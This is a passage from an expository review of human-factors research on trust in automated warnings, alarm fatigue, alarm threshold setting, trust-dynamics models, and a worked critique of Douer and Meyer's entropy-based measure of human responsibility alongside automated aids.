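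Dixon and colleagues warn that their data do not establish that people have two separate kinds of trust, one in alarms and one in silence. A single level of trust in each user could explain the same results if false alarms lowered it a lot, misses lowered it a little, and reliance declined sooner than compliance as trust fell. False alarms would then damage both compliance and reliance, while misses would damage only reliance, as in the joystick experiment.

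Rice's results are harder to explain with a single level of trust. If false alarms lower trust more than misses do, they should reduce both compliance and reliance more, yet misses reduced reliance more. *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation* (Rice and Hunt, 2009) compared four theoretical models with data from a task in which an aid gave its recommendation before each image. Rice and Hunt concluded that only a model with more than one process could account for what people did. This leaves open whether those processes are kinds of trust.

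### Trust and use

Trust is an attitude towards the system, while compliance and reliance are behaviours. Much of the research does not keep them separate. Wiczorek and colleagues, for instance, call compliance and reliance two types of trust and infer them from cutoffs. Fike et al., writing about trust in AI, by contrast treat trust as a psychological state that precedes action and differs from reliance. They base this on Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model of trust in organisations, which separates beliefs about another party from the willingness to take a risk on them.

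Compliance and trust do not always go together. A hotel guest who hears a fire alarm at three in the morning may be convinced that somebody has burnt some toast and still walk down eight flights of stairs, because being wrong would be terrible. A nurse may trust a bedside monitor and still be slow to answer it because another patient has collapsed.

Even ideal users with the same opinion of a system can behave differently. After a red light from the better factory system, the skilled inspector should move the cutoff less than half as far as the weaker inspector. Someone who used the cutoffs to measure trust would wrongly conclude that the skilled inspector trusted the light less.

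Asking people about their trust cannot simply replace observing their behaviour, however. The students in the digit task rated their confidence after each decision. The accuracy of the red cues had a large effect on whether they relied on green cues, but no detectable effect on how much confidence a green cue gave them. To study the role of trust, researchers therefore have to measure attitude and behaviour separately and examine how the two are related.

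Researchers usually use mediation analysis to test whether trust explains the effect of false alarms on compliance. If false alarms reduce both compliance and ratings of trust, and people with lower ratings comply less than others who had the same number of false alarms, then trust may account for part of the effect. The evidence is not conclusive, because the experimenter controls the false alarms but not the trust. People may comply less because they trust the alarm less, or they may give it a low rating because they notice that they have been ignoring it.

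The order of measurement can help separate these possibilities. Chancey (2013) notes in *The Role of Trust as a Mediator* that several studies that accounted for this order did not confirm that trust linked a system's properties to people's responses. He suggests that other variables might predict the responses better, and advises caution about defining trust as a type of behaviour.

Chancey and Handley proposed a more detailed theory, in which a system's errors can affect behaviour through trust only if the operator faces a noticeable choice and depending on the system carries some risk. Their participants flew a simulated aircraft, with a signalling system as a secondary task. Each participant used one system that was 90% reliable and one that was 60% reliable. In half of the design the errors were mostly false alarms, and in the other half they were mostly misses. Participants were in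 either a high-risk or a low-risk group, and they rated their trust in three aspects of the system: performance (how well it works), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers meant it to do).

Trust mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance, but the statistical evidence favoured the view that it did not mediate the effect of misses on reliance. When Chancey and Handley analysed the aspects of trust separately, purpose played a part in compliance and process in reliance, but only in the high-risk group. They conclude that compliance and reliance do not reflect two types of trust.

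Their proposal about choice could plausibly explain the difference. When an alarm sounds, the pilot has to respond, even if only by dismissing it, and may well ask whether the system is believable. During hours of silence, nothing requires the pilot to decide whether to check. A pilot who looks at the engine gauges less and less over a quiet month may never have formed an opinion about how often the indicator misses ice. Training meant to give operators better-founded trust in a system may therefore change how they respond to its alarms without changing how they check between alarms.

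## How responses to warnings change with experience

A pilot who has flown with an ice indicator for a year may respond to its light differently from how she did in her first week. She may have learnt how often the indicator errs, and her trust in it may have risen or fallen. She may have become better at recognising ice from the sound of the engine. She may also encounter ice less often because she now avoids the weather that produces it.

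Trust aside, an ideal user would adjust to each of these changes, and the adjustments can be large. If practice raised the factory inspector's d′ from 1 to 2.3, the best shift in the cutoff after a red light would shrink by more than half, even though the light had not changed. If the factory improved its machines and the defect rate fell from 40% to 10%, a red light would be right 44% of the time instead of 82%. A manager who notices that the inspector accepts more items after a red light than last year therefore cannot tell whether the inspector has lost trust in the light, become more skilled or noticed that defects are rarer.

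### Crying wolf

The usual explanation for why people stop answering alarms is that too many have been false, as in Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied this effect in *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms* (1984). He led volunteers to expect an electric shock, called it off, and later threatened them with one again. Physical signs of fear, such as a raised heart rate, were weaker the second time, and Breznitz concluded that a false alarm makes a warning less credible. He measured fear, though, and a person who is less afraid of an alarm can still act on it.

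Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured whether people actually responded to alarms. They gave 138 undergraduates a demanding hand-eye coordination task and interrupted it with coloured lights and cockpit alarm sounds. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students answered alarms at a rate close to the share they could expect to be true. The remaining 10% or so answered all or none.

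Most of these students seem to have been probability matching, although someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones does better to answer all of them or none. People also match probabilities in tasks without alarms. Ellerby and Tunney, in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, describe a general tendency to spread choices over the available options even when this lowers the total reward, and mention research that treats it as an instinctive response. Another suggested explanation is that people see patterns in random sequences and try to predict the next event. Outside the laboratory that would be reasonable, since false alarms often do follow a pattern, as when a sensor errs on damp mornings.

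People can respond at a rate close to the alarm's reliability without matching. A student who could tell perfectly which alarms were true would also answer 75% of them when 75% were true, and would make no errors. To tell whether people are matching, a researcher has to know which alarms they answered as well as how many. The experiment by Manzey and colleagues showed that people may not match at all when they can check an alarm against other data.

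Experience teaches people to ignore some poor warnings. In *Use of Warnings in an Attentionally Demanding Detection Task*, Maltz and Meyer (2001) showed participants a green or red cue before the numbers they had to monitor. Performance improved in every condition, and participants tended to ignore cues with little or no validity and to rely only on highly valid ones. Students in the experiment Meyer published the same year, however, kept responding to worthless warnings until the end. The displays may explain the difference, because a cue that appears before the stimulus is probably easier to ignore than one built into it. Still, the mere presence of cues affected how readily Maltz and Meyer's participants took risks.

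### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Hospital staff hear far more alarms than any laboratory participant. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* reports about 820 alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care, and cites studies in which over 80% of alarms required no clinical action. "Alarm fatigue" means the slower and less frequent responses that follow, or sometimes the desensitisation that supposedly causes them. According to *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, reported 98 alarm-related patient injuries between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal.

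The rate of false alarms depends heavily on how they are defined. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites one study in which 70.8% of alarms were valid, and another in which only 16.9% correctly identified a change in the patient or a problem with a machine. Part of this gap may reflect the difference between true alarms and useful ones. If a monitor signals a brief dip in oxygen and the level recovers within seconds, the alarm is accurate but the nurse has nothing to do. An engineer would count it as correct and the nurse would count it as false, so they would calculate different positive predictive values from the same record.

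In one study covered by the review *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. Records of behaviour suggest a milder problem. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) covers 396,011 monitor alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. The urban and academic departments had an alarm every 30 seconds on average, and the rural one had an alarm every two minutes. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one.

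Staff responded slightly more slowly when there were more alarms. An extra 128 alarms per hour added one second to the median response time for high-severity alarms, while about five extra added one second for low-severity alarms. Doubling the load from 120 alarms per hour, the average in the busier departments, would therefore add about one second for high-severity alarms and, if the relationship is linear, about 25 seconds for low-severity alarms.

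These results do not rule out alarm fatigue. The regression relates confirmation times to the number of alarms per hour, and much the same staff presumably worked in busy and quiet hours, so it would not show whether years of useless alarms had made everyone slower at all times. Staff can also confirm an alarm without examining the patient. But the difference between 11 and 132 seconds looks more like triage than general indifference to noise.

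### When ignoring an alarm is rational

An alarm that is right 20% of the time is worth answering if responding to a true alarm does more than four times as much good as responding to a false one does harm. Walking to a bedside takes a minute, and the patient might be dying, so by this rule a nurse should answer almost every alarm.

There are too many alarms. A nurse with two patients who each produce 820 alarms a day would hear about 68 an hour, and answering them at half a minute each would take 34 minutes of every hour. Answering an alarm means giving up whatever else the nurse could have done in that time, and this loss grows as the alarms multiply. Leaving a low-severity alarm unanswered may therefore be the right decision, even if someone who later examined that alarm alone would call it careless.

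Habitually ignoring alarms also limits what people learn about them, an effect that a calculation for a single alarm leaves out. People who answer an alarm usually find out whether it was true, but those who ignore it may never know. A nurse who has stopped responding to a faulty monitor could therefore keep ignoring it long after a technician has repaired it. Laboratory participants rarely face this problem, because most experiments give them feedback after each trial on whether they were right.

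People also rely too much on unreliable aids. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites evidence that when a diagnostic aid's reliability drops below about 75% (a d′ of about 1.35), people may keep depending on it even though they would do better to ignore it.

### Better operators and worse warnings

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have low positive predictive values. The cause, as with the ice indicator, is that the danger is rare. The calculation for that indicator assumed that the weather determined the hazard rate, but in many workplaces the person who receives the warnings strongly influences that rate.

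In *Why Better Operators Receive Worse Warnings*, Meyer and Bitan (2002) found that better operators receive a larger share of false alarms among their warnings. A good operator keeps the process steady and corrects small problems early, so fewer hazards develop. The warning system is still just as likely to give a false alarm when there is no hazard, and this situation is now more common. Meyer and Bitan showed this result for binary warnings about binary events, then demonstrated it in an experiment with a process control task.

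Suppose a system detects 90% of hazards and gives a false alarm on 10% of the occasions without one. Two operators use identical copies of it. Hazards develop on 20% of occasions under the first operator and on 5% under the second, who is better at preventing them. For every 1,000 occasions, this gives:

| | First operator (hazards on 20%) | Second operator (hazards on 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 180 | 45 |
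| False alarms | 80 | 95 |
| Missed hazards | 20 | 5 |
| Correct silences | 720 | 855 |
| Positive predictive value | 69% | 32% |
| Negative predictive value | 97.3% | 99.4% |

The better operator hears fewer alarms overall but more false ones, and can rely more safely on the absence of an alarm. With the factory's payoffs, the break-even probability is 40%, so an operator with no evidence besides the alarm should act on every alarm in the first column and none in the second. A manager who compared the two operators' responses might therefore discipline the better one for negligence.

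A warning's observed validity therefore depends partly on how its user behaves. For example, two drivers might have the same collision warning system, but one follows other cars closely and brakes late, while the other keeps a long gap. The first might accurately report that the system helped them narrowly avoid several collisions, and the second might just as accurately report that it only reacts to parked cars and road signs.

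Hit and false-alarm rates are a fairer basis for comparing systems because they do not depend on how often hazards occur. But these rates do change if the operator affects the kind of hazards that occur and not just their number. An operator who prevents all the obvious hazards leaves mainly the subtle ones, which the sensor is more likely to miss. But steady control may also prevent some false alarms by keeping readings away from the threshold.

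This feedback is most dangerous when hazards become common again. An operator who works well faces few hazards, so the alarm is often wrong and she reasonably learns to ignore it. Suppose she falls ill and tells a less skilled colleague who takes over to ignore it too. Hazards become more frequent and the alarm is now right 69% of the time, but nobody is acting on it. The colleague may need many shifts to discover that the advice was sound only for the first operator.

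### Users who set their own thresholds

Some systems let users adjust the alarm threshold to try to address this problem, but working out how far to adjust it takes some calculation. The second operator in the table experiences 19 false alarms for every missed hazard, while the first experiences four. The second operator would probably want to raise the threshold, and would be right to, because the ideal β is proportional to the odds against a hazard, which are 19 to 1 for the second operator and 4 to 1 for the first.

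Botzer, Meyer and colleagues (2010), in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, tested whether people could find the right threshold for a cue. In their first experiment, 72 engineering students inspected simulated products using only a red or green cue, whose threshold they set by moving a line along a bar. Either 15% or 85% of the products were faulty. Students lost 120 points for a miss and 50 for a false alarm, or the other way round. They could change the threshold after every ten products. One group saw the predictive values for each possible setting, another saw the hit and false-alarm rates, and a third saw neither.

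The students tended to move the threshold in the right direction, but usually not far enough, a pattern psychologists call "sluggish beta". When the costs of misses and false alarms were swapped, the ideal threshold moved by about 1.7 units of ln β, but the students moved theirs by less than 0.5 on average. They responded better to changes in the fault rate, and those who saw predictive values came close to the ideal adjustment. This group lost an average of 8.7 points per product, compared with 9.9 for the group that saw hit and false-alarm rates and 11.8 for the group that saw neither.

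Practice helped only a little. Over the four blocks of ten products, the students adjusted slightly more to the fault rate, but they did not learn to give the payoffs their proper weight. The time they spent on each setting fell from about 17 seconds in the first block to 10 in the last. They seem to have settled on a strategy early and kept to it.

Botzer and colleagues asked the 57 students in a second experiment how they had chosen. Many described a rule of thumb of making one kind of indication right about 95% of the time while keeping the other at about 85%. The rule is easy to follow if predictive values are on the screen, and it worked well when the fault rate mattered more than the payoffs. But the students had all taken statistics courses, which may be where they got the 95% figure.

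Botzer and colleagues warn that the same rule could fail badly with rare hazards, because users would insist on a high positive predictive value and detect almost nothing. The ice indicator missed about two thirds of the ice at a threshold where half of its alarms were true, and it would miss about 86% if a pilot wanted 80% of them to be true. Botzer and colleagues did not test such low hazard rates. They recommend calculating thresholds and setting them automatically wherever possible.

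*The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* (Meyer and Sheridan, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion by analysing what a user would need to know. Users struggle to judge the best threshold because they react strongly to false alarms, and they have difficulty collecting the information they need to set it. Both problems are worse for good operators. Someone who experiences five missed hazards in 1,000 occasions has very little evidence about misses and plenty of irritating evidence about false alarms.

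### Tracking trust from trial to trial

Lee and Moray (1992) asked people to rate their trust in automation throughout an experiment, whereas most studies measure it once, with a questionnaire at the end. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which could run automatically or by hand. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), the experiment had 10 training trials and 50 experimental ones over three days, with pump faults on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

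Lee and Moray described this with a time-series model. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) gives its basic form as

Trust(t) = φ₁ Trust(t − 1) + A₁ Performance(t)

Here φ₁ is the share of the previous trial's trust that carries over, and A₁ is the weight given to what has just happened. The full model also has a term for faults. If φ₁ were 0.8, a fault that immediately lowered trust by 20 points would leave it 16 points lower one trial later, and about 2 points lower after ten trials, than it would have been without the fault. The equation therefore allows for both a sudden loss of trust and a gradual recovery.

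Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that operators' use of a plant's automatic controls depended on both their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control. A time-series model with trust, self-confidence and a constant bias for each person explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used the automatic controls. An operator who becomes more skilled and confident may therefore switch to manual control even if her trust in the automation hasn't changed. However, some of the explained variance comes from the individual biases, which describe lasting differences between people rather than changes in a person over time.

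Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, use a Bayesian model that represents a person's trust after each task by a Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β. (This β is unrelated to the response criterion.) Each success by the machine adds wˢ to α, and each failure adds wᶠ to β. The predicted trust is α/(α + β). For most people in their data, wᶠ was larger than wˢ, so a failure counted for more than a success.

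The model implies that trust settles down with experience. Take a person who starts with α = 100 and β = 50, and for whom a success adds 20 and a failure adds 50. An immediate failure would reduce trust from 0.67 to 0.50. After 100 tasks with a machine that succeeds 90% of the time, trust would be about 0.78, and one more failure would lower it by less than two points. If the machine's reliability is r, trust eventually approaches

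r wˢ / (r wˢ + (1 − r) wᶠ)

This person's trust rating also approaches about 0.78, well below the machine's reliability of 0.9. Only someone who gave successes and failures equal weight would end up at 0.9. Trust can therefore be stable but inaccurate, at least if we read the rating as an estimate of how often the machine is right.

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. An automatic detector with 70%, 80% or 90% reliability helped them, and they rated their trust in it after each of 100 trials. The model learnt from each participant's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that. Its average error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for another model, OPTIMo. OPTIMo normally also uses data on the user's behaviour, such as interventions,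 but Guo and Yang left these out to compare the three models on equal terms, so the results may understate OPTIMo's accuracy.

Lee and Moray's equation gives less weight to older events, whereas in Guo and Yang's model a failure on the first trial counts as much as one on the last, so only the totals matter. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that, in trial-by-trial studies, people give more weight to recent events and their beliefs often have not settled by the end of the experiment. This favours some form of forgetting. Forgetting also makes sense if the machine may have changed, which Guo and Yang exclude by assuming constant reliability. Their model also treats every error alike, so it cannot represent someone who has stopped trusting the machine's alarms but still trusts that no alarm means no hazard.

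Newer studies have not settled how trust develops. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) followed lay users of an AI model through 15 cases and found that their trust declined on average. Once the analysis controlled for the experimental conditions, the order of the cases no longer explained a significant part of the variation. The study also tried to model how closely trust followed the system's actual trustworthiness over time, but the models overfitted because they were too flexible for the available data. *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (2025) aims to predict both what drivers think during automated driving and how much they rely on the automation, which can differ.

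Averages hide much of this variation. Guo and Yang sorted their participants into three groups: "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust changed and then stabilized, "oscillators", whose trust fluctuated throughout, and "disbelievers", who gave very low ratings throughout. One of the two measures they used for sorting was the model's own prediction error, so the first group is, more or less by definition, made up of people the model fits. But the raw ratings clearly show four participants who almost always reported very low trust. Averaging the ratings of all 39 people would have hidden this pattern and made trust look slightly lower across the whole group.

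Averaging over time causes a similar problem. Suppose one operator answers every alarm in the first half of a session and none in the second, while another answers a random half throughout. Both respond to 50% of alarms, but the first switches from one perfectly predictable rule to another, while the second is unpredictable throughout. Pooled data would give both operators the same score on Douer and Meyer's entropy measure, which assumes that behaviour is stable.

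## Theoretical responsibility, the share of an ideal user

The entropy measure that does not distinguish between those two operators is the core of Douer and Meyer's Responsibility Quantification model, or ResQu. Theoretical responsibility is the value of this measure for an ideal user. It can be calculated from the frequency of the hazard, the payoffs, the system's d′ and β, and the user's d′, without observing anyone.

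### Entropy and the formula

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For an event with probability p, it is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no event, and a certain event has an entropy of zero. An event with a 2% chance still has an entropy of 0.14 bits.

Now imagine a colleague who sits behind the factory inspector and tries to guess whether the inspector will reject each item. She can't see the items. Let X be the inspector's action and Y the colour of the light. H(X) is her uncertainty about the action when she can't see the light either. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty she has left, on average, once she sees the light. Douer and Meyer define the human's responsibility as the ratio of the two:

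Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

H(X,Y) is the entropy of action and light together, so subtracting the entropy of the light leaves whatever the light does not settle. The ratio is 0 if the light always gives the action away, and 1 if it gives no clue to it. (In the factory study, Douer and Meyer misprint the numerator of the second version as H(X,Y) − H(X), which is the uncertainty about the light given the action.)

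One minus this ratio is Theil's uncertainty coefficient, an established statistic that measures the proportion of the uncertainty about one variable that knowing another removes. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it works for categories such as "accept" and "reject" and for relationships of any shape.

The full model also covers machines that act as well as advise. For these machines, Douer and Meyer replace X with Z, the action finally taken, because a car's emergency brakes, for example, may override its driver. The factory inspector's decision is always final, so Z and X are the same.

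### The weaker inspector's 12%

Take the inspector with a d′ of 1 and the system with a d′ of 2.3 and a β of 1. After a red light, the ideal cutoff is −1.95, at which the inspector rejects 99.3% of the defective items and 92.6% of the intact ones. Since 82.3% of the red items are defective, the chance of a rejection after red is

0.823 × 0.993 + 0.177 × 0.926 = 0.981

After a green light, the cutoff is +1.95, and the inspector rejects 7.4% of the defective items and 0.7% of the intact ones. Only 8.7% of the items with a green light are defective, so the overall chance of a rejection is about 0.013.

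| Light | Share of items | Chance of rejection | Entropy of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 42.5% | 98.1% | 0.1361 bits |
| Green | 57.5% | 1.3% | 0.1004 bits |

Weighting the two entropies by how often each colour appears gives H(X|Y) = 0.116 bits. Overall, the inspector rejects 42.4% of the items, so H(X) = 0.983 bits. The ratio H(X|Y)/H(X) is 0.118, or 12%.

The 12% is a share of the colleague's uncertainty, not the share of cases that the inspector decides. As calculated earlier, the ideal inspector overrules the light on only 1.6% of the items, which raises accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. The 12% is so much higher because rare surprises account for a lot of uncertainty.

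The figure also does not depend on whether overruling the light improves decisions. An inspector who overruled the same number of red and green lights at random would also score 12%, while lowering accuracy by about 1.1 points. An ideal user would not do this, so in theoretical responsibility, at least, every departure from the light has a reason.

### Sensitivity and mismatched criteria

The same calculation for all four pairs of user and system gives the values that Douer and Meyer report:

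| User's d′ | System's d′ | Theoretical responsibility | Items on which the user overrules the light | Gain in accuracy over following the light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 18.3% | 5.1 points |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 12% | 1.6% | 0.3 points |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 87% | 28.9% | 19.7 points |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 9.8% | 5.7 points |

The share is largest for a skilled user with a poor system and smallest for a poor user with a good one, as one would hope. In the first and last rows, user and system are equally good, yet the share is 69% when both are weak and 47% when both are strong. According to Douer and Meyer, this is because a weak light adds little information, so even a weak inspector has to rely mostly on examining the item. The strong inspector's judgement counts for a smaller share but gains the factory slightly more, 5.7 points against 5.1.

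A mismatch in criteria can change the result completely. If the system keeps its d′ of 2.3 but has a β of 0.03, the weaker inspector's share rises from 12% to 73%. This system turns the light red for 79% of the items, and a red item is about as likely to be intact as defective. The ideal inspector rejects 65% of the red items, which leaves the colleague with 0.93 bits of uncertainty about each. After a green light, the inspector accepts practically everything, so there is nothing left to guess. Multiplying 0.786 by 0.933 gives 0.733 bits, and H(X) is almost exactly one bit. (The misprinted formula would give 48% here, so Douer and Meyer evidently calculated with the correct one. For the 12% case the two versions happen to agree.)

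Douer and Meyer call this prediction non-intuitive, because the inspector has to take over much of the work from a far better detector. It is also a reason to be wary of treating a high share as a goal, since a factory could raise its inspectors' share by setting the light badly. The inspector's ideal score falls from 70.7 points per 100 items to about 42 when the loose system replaces the matched one.

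For the weapon system mentioned earlier, Douer and Meyer calculated the operator's share with d′ from 0.6 to 3 for both operator and machine, and with targets making up 20% of the objects. When both used the same criterion, the operator's share was below 20% if the machine's d′ was more than double the operator's. When the machine was three times as sensitive as the operator, the share was under 10% if their criteria were similar, but between 40% and 50% if the criteria differed by a factor of more than ten. When the operator was three times as sensitive as the machine, the machine's criterion made no difference because the operator had little use for its advice.

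### A dairy where the share is zero

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the formula to a cheese factory in Israel. Each of the factory's 30 milk containers has a sensor that signals when the container is empty. The control-room operator then presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a short circuit makes a sensor signal that a container is empty when it still holds milk.

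Each container runs empty 4.8 times a day on average, so about one alert in 4,000 is false. The operators estimated that nine times out of ten they could tell from memory whether a container was empty. Flushing a full container costs 5,040 shekels on average, while walking over to inspect an empty one costs 750 shekels in lost production. If an alert arrives when the operator remembers the container as full, the probability that it is empty is still 99.8%, so flushing it has an expected cost of about 11 shekels and inspecting it about 748. The ideal operator therefore flushes after every alert and at no other time, which makes H(X|Y) zero.

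The conclusion holds even with fairly large errors in the costs, but it assumes that the operator's memory is equally good every time. Walking to the container would be justified only if the operator's evidence for a false alert were about 600 times as probable with milk in the container as without. An average recollection is only nine times as probable. But a container's milk lasts about four hours, and an operator who filled this one a few minutes ago may well have evidence that strong. An ideal operator would then inspect the container, so the true share of responsibility would be slightly above zero.

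### Two propositions and a faulty limit

Douer and Meyer state two general results for ideal users. First, the human's share decreases as the system's d′ increases, and increases with the human's own d′. Second, when the same payoffs apply to both, the share approaches 0 as the ratio of the system's d′ to the human's grows without limit, and approaches 1 as that ratio shrinks towards 0.

The first proposition needs a condition about payoffs, which Douer and Meyer do not state. Suppose the ice indicator has a d′ of 2.3 and a β of 1, and ice is rare and usually harmless, so that a pilot should turn on the heating only if ice is more likely than not. A pilot with a d′ of 1 then has a share of 78%, while a more skilled pilot, with a d′ of 2.3, has a share of only 69%. The weaker pilot hardly ever finds enough evidence to act, and such rare actions are hard to predict even for someone who can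 see the light. The more skilled pilot acts about 24 times as often, mostly when there is ice, which is also when the light tends to be on. Douer and Meyer varied the other parameters to check their conclusions, but they claim only that the conclusions hold when the human and the system have the same payoffs and the same estimate of how common targets are.

The second proposition has a more serious problem, even with matched payoffs. If an inspector who always knows whether an item is defective uses the system whose d′ is 2.3, R is zero, so the proposition implies a share of 1. But this inspector rejects exactly the defective items, and 82% of the items given a red light are defective, compared with 9% of those given a green one. Seeing the light therefore reduces a colleague's uncertainty about the inspector's action from 0.971 bits to 0.531, which makes the inspector's share 55%.

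The proof goes wrong in its last step. Douer and Meyer correctly show that the combined sensitivity of human and machine approaches the human's own as R shrinks, so an ideal user decides almost entirely on their own evidence. They then infer that the user's action is independent of the system's output, which does not follow. Two people who read the same thermometer will report similar temperatures even if they never speak to each other. Similarly, if the system has any ability to detect the true state of the item, its output is related to that state. The action of a user who can also recognise that state is related to it too, so the action and the output are related to each other.

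For a user who approaches perfection beside a fixed system, the share in fact approaches

H(T|Y) / H(T)

where T is the true state of the item. This is the proportion of the uncertainty about the item that the light leaves unresolved. It is 55% for the system with a d′ of 2.3 and 89% for the one with a d′ of 1, and it reaches 100% only for a light that carries no information. The ratio of the two sensitivities therefore cannot determine the limit. If the system's d′ were 6 and the user's were 60, R would be one tenth, yet the user's share would be about 1.5%.

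It would have been easy to miss this in Douer and Meyer's charts. They cover sensitivities between 0.6 and 3, so R can be less than a third only if the system's d′ is below 1, and every case with a very low R therefore also had a weak system. Within that range, their observation that the human is almost fully responsible when R is very low is a fair approximation.

The half of the proposition about very large R is more likely to hold, at least when the user stays the same and the system keeps improving. An almost perfect warning light leaves the user hardly anything to correct, so the ideal user follows it.

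### Agreement without influence

The difference between independent judgement and statistical independence also causes problems in cases far from the limit. Suppose that both the inspector and the system are perfect. They agree on every item, so the inspector's action can always be predicted from the light, and the inspector's share is zero. The share is still zero if the inspector has taped over the light and never sees it. Douer and Meyer write in the factory study that at zero the human's actions are "exclusively determined by the system's classifications", which is plainly false of an inspector who never sees the light.

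The same problem arises with less extreme users. An inspector with a d′ of 2.3 who ignores an equally good system has a share of about 77%, although the light has no effect on what the inspector does. (An ideal user would not ignore such a system, but the formula can be applied to any pattern of behaviour.) The share is 23 percentage points below 100% because the inspector and the system tend to pick out the same defective items.

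Among people who ignore the accurate light, the score in fact rises as their judgement gets worse:

| Inspector who ignores the light | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| Perfect judgement | 55% |
| d′ = 2.3 | 77% |
| d′ = 1.0 | 94% |
| Tosses a coin | 100% |

All four decide without any help from the system. Only the coin-tosser gets the full score, for actions unrelated to the items.

The opposite error is also possible. Suppose an electrician wires the accurate light backwards, so that it turns green for suspected defects. An inspector who cannot see the items but knows about the wiring should reject every green item and accept every red one. The inspector would be right 87.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a machine that acted on its own light. The inspector's share is still zero, because the light fully predicts the action. Knowing how to interpret a signal may be a valuable contribution,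 but it adds nothing to the share if the interpretation never varies.

The ratio can also be undefined. In the process-control example from the previous section, the better operator should never act if the alarm is her only evidence. Her action then has zero entropy with or without knowledge of the alarm, so the formula divides zero by zero. One could say that she contributes nothing, or that by not acting on the alarm she prevents 95 unnecessary interventions that the machine would have made in every 1,000 occasions.

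### What a unique share can mean

Douer and Meyer describe their measure as the human's "unique comparative" share, the part of the outcome that could not have come from the automation. On this reading, the case of a perfect inspector working with a perfect system does not count against the measure, because the inspector contributes a great deal but nothing that the system would not have supplied. Douer and Meyer (2023) write in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* that at a share of zero, "the same outcomes would be achieved without human involvement."

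This is a good answer to the complaint that zero is too low for someone who did the whole job properly. An employer might think the same way about a second night guard who always notices exactly what the first one notices. However, the same outcomes would also occur without the system. If zero means that the human is dispensable, so is the system, and its unique share should be zero too. The measure and Theil's coefficient add up to 1, but the remainder after the human's share can't all be assigned to the machine, because it includes everything both would have got right separately. For the skilled inspector who ignores the light, this overlap makes up the whole remaining 23%.

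The answer also fails for the light with the reversed wiring. Without the inspector, a machine that followed its own light would make the opposite decision on every item, so the outcomes would be as different as possible even though the inspector's share is zero. Removing the person is a different test from predicting what the person will do, and the two give the same result only if the machine on its own would do what the person does with its output.

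Uniqueness also depends on what one counts as the machine's contribution. The full model conditions on everything the machine registers and calculates, including the reading behind the light. For the weapon system, Douer and Meyer condition only on the machine's yes-or-no classification, and the factory calculations use the same simplification. This affects the result because the reading gives the colleague a further clue to the inspector's action. A reading far above the cutoff makes a defect, and therefore a rejection, more likely than a reading just over it. For the perfect inspector beside the system with a d′ of 2.3, conditioning on the reading lowers the share from 55% to about 42%. Both figures are valid, since the first measures what the inspector adds to the light and the second what the inspector adds to the sensor.

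Isolating the light's influence would require breaking the connection between the light and the items. Suppose the factory secretly disconnects the light from its sensor and lets it turn red at random for 42.5% of the items, while the inspector keeps using the same cutoffs. Any remaining association between light and action must then come from the inspector's response to the light. Both the inspector who ignores the light and the perfect inspector would score 100%.

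For ideal users of the accurate system, the skilled inspector's share would rise from 47% to about 90%, and the weaker inspector's from 12% to about 24%. Most of the skilled inspector's apparent dependence on the light was therefore agreement between two good detectors looking at the same item. The weaker inspector's share is low because this inspector actually follows the light nearly all the time, even when it is random.

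## Measured responsibility, the share of real users

Real inspectors seldom use the cutoffs in those calculations, and some may not keep to a fixed cutoff. Measured responsibility is the same entropy ratio computed from what people did. The researcher counts how often a person rejected items after a red light and after a green one, and uses these frequencies in place of the ideal user's probabilities.

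Suppose an inspector sees 50 items, 21 with a red light and 29 with a green one, and accepts two of the red items and rejects three of the green ones. The inspector disagrees with the light only five times, but the measured responsibility is 47%, whether those five decisions were right or wrong.

### Two experiments in a simulated factory

Douer and Meyer ran two experiments with the factory task, the first with 60 students at Tel Aviv University and the second with 30. Most were engineering undergraduates. The rectangle appeared in a different place each time so that nobody could mark a cutoff with a finger on the screen. Participants had up to 30 seconds to decide, then saw whether they had been right and how many points they had won or lost.

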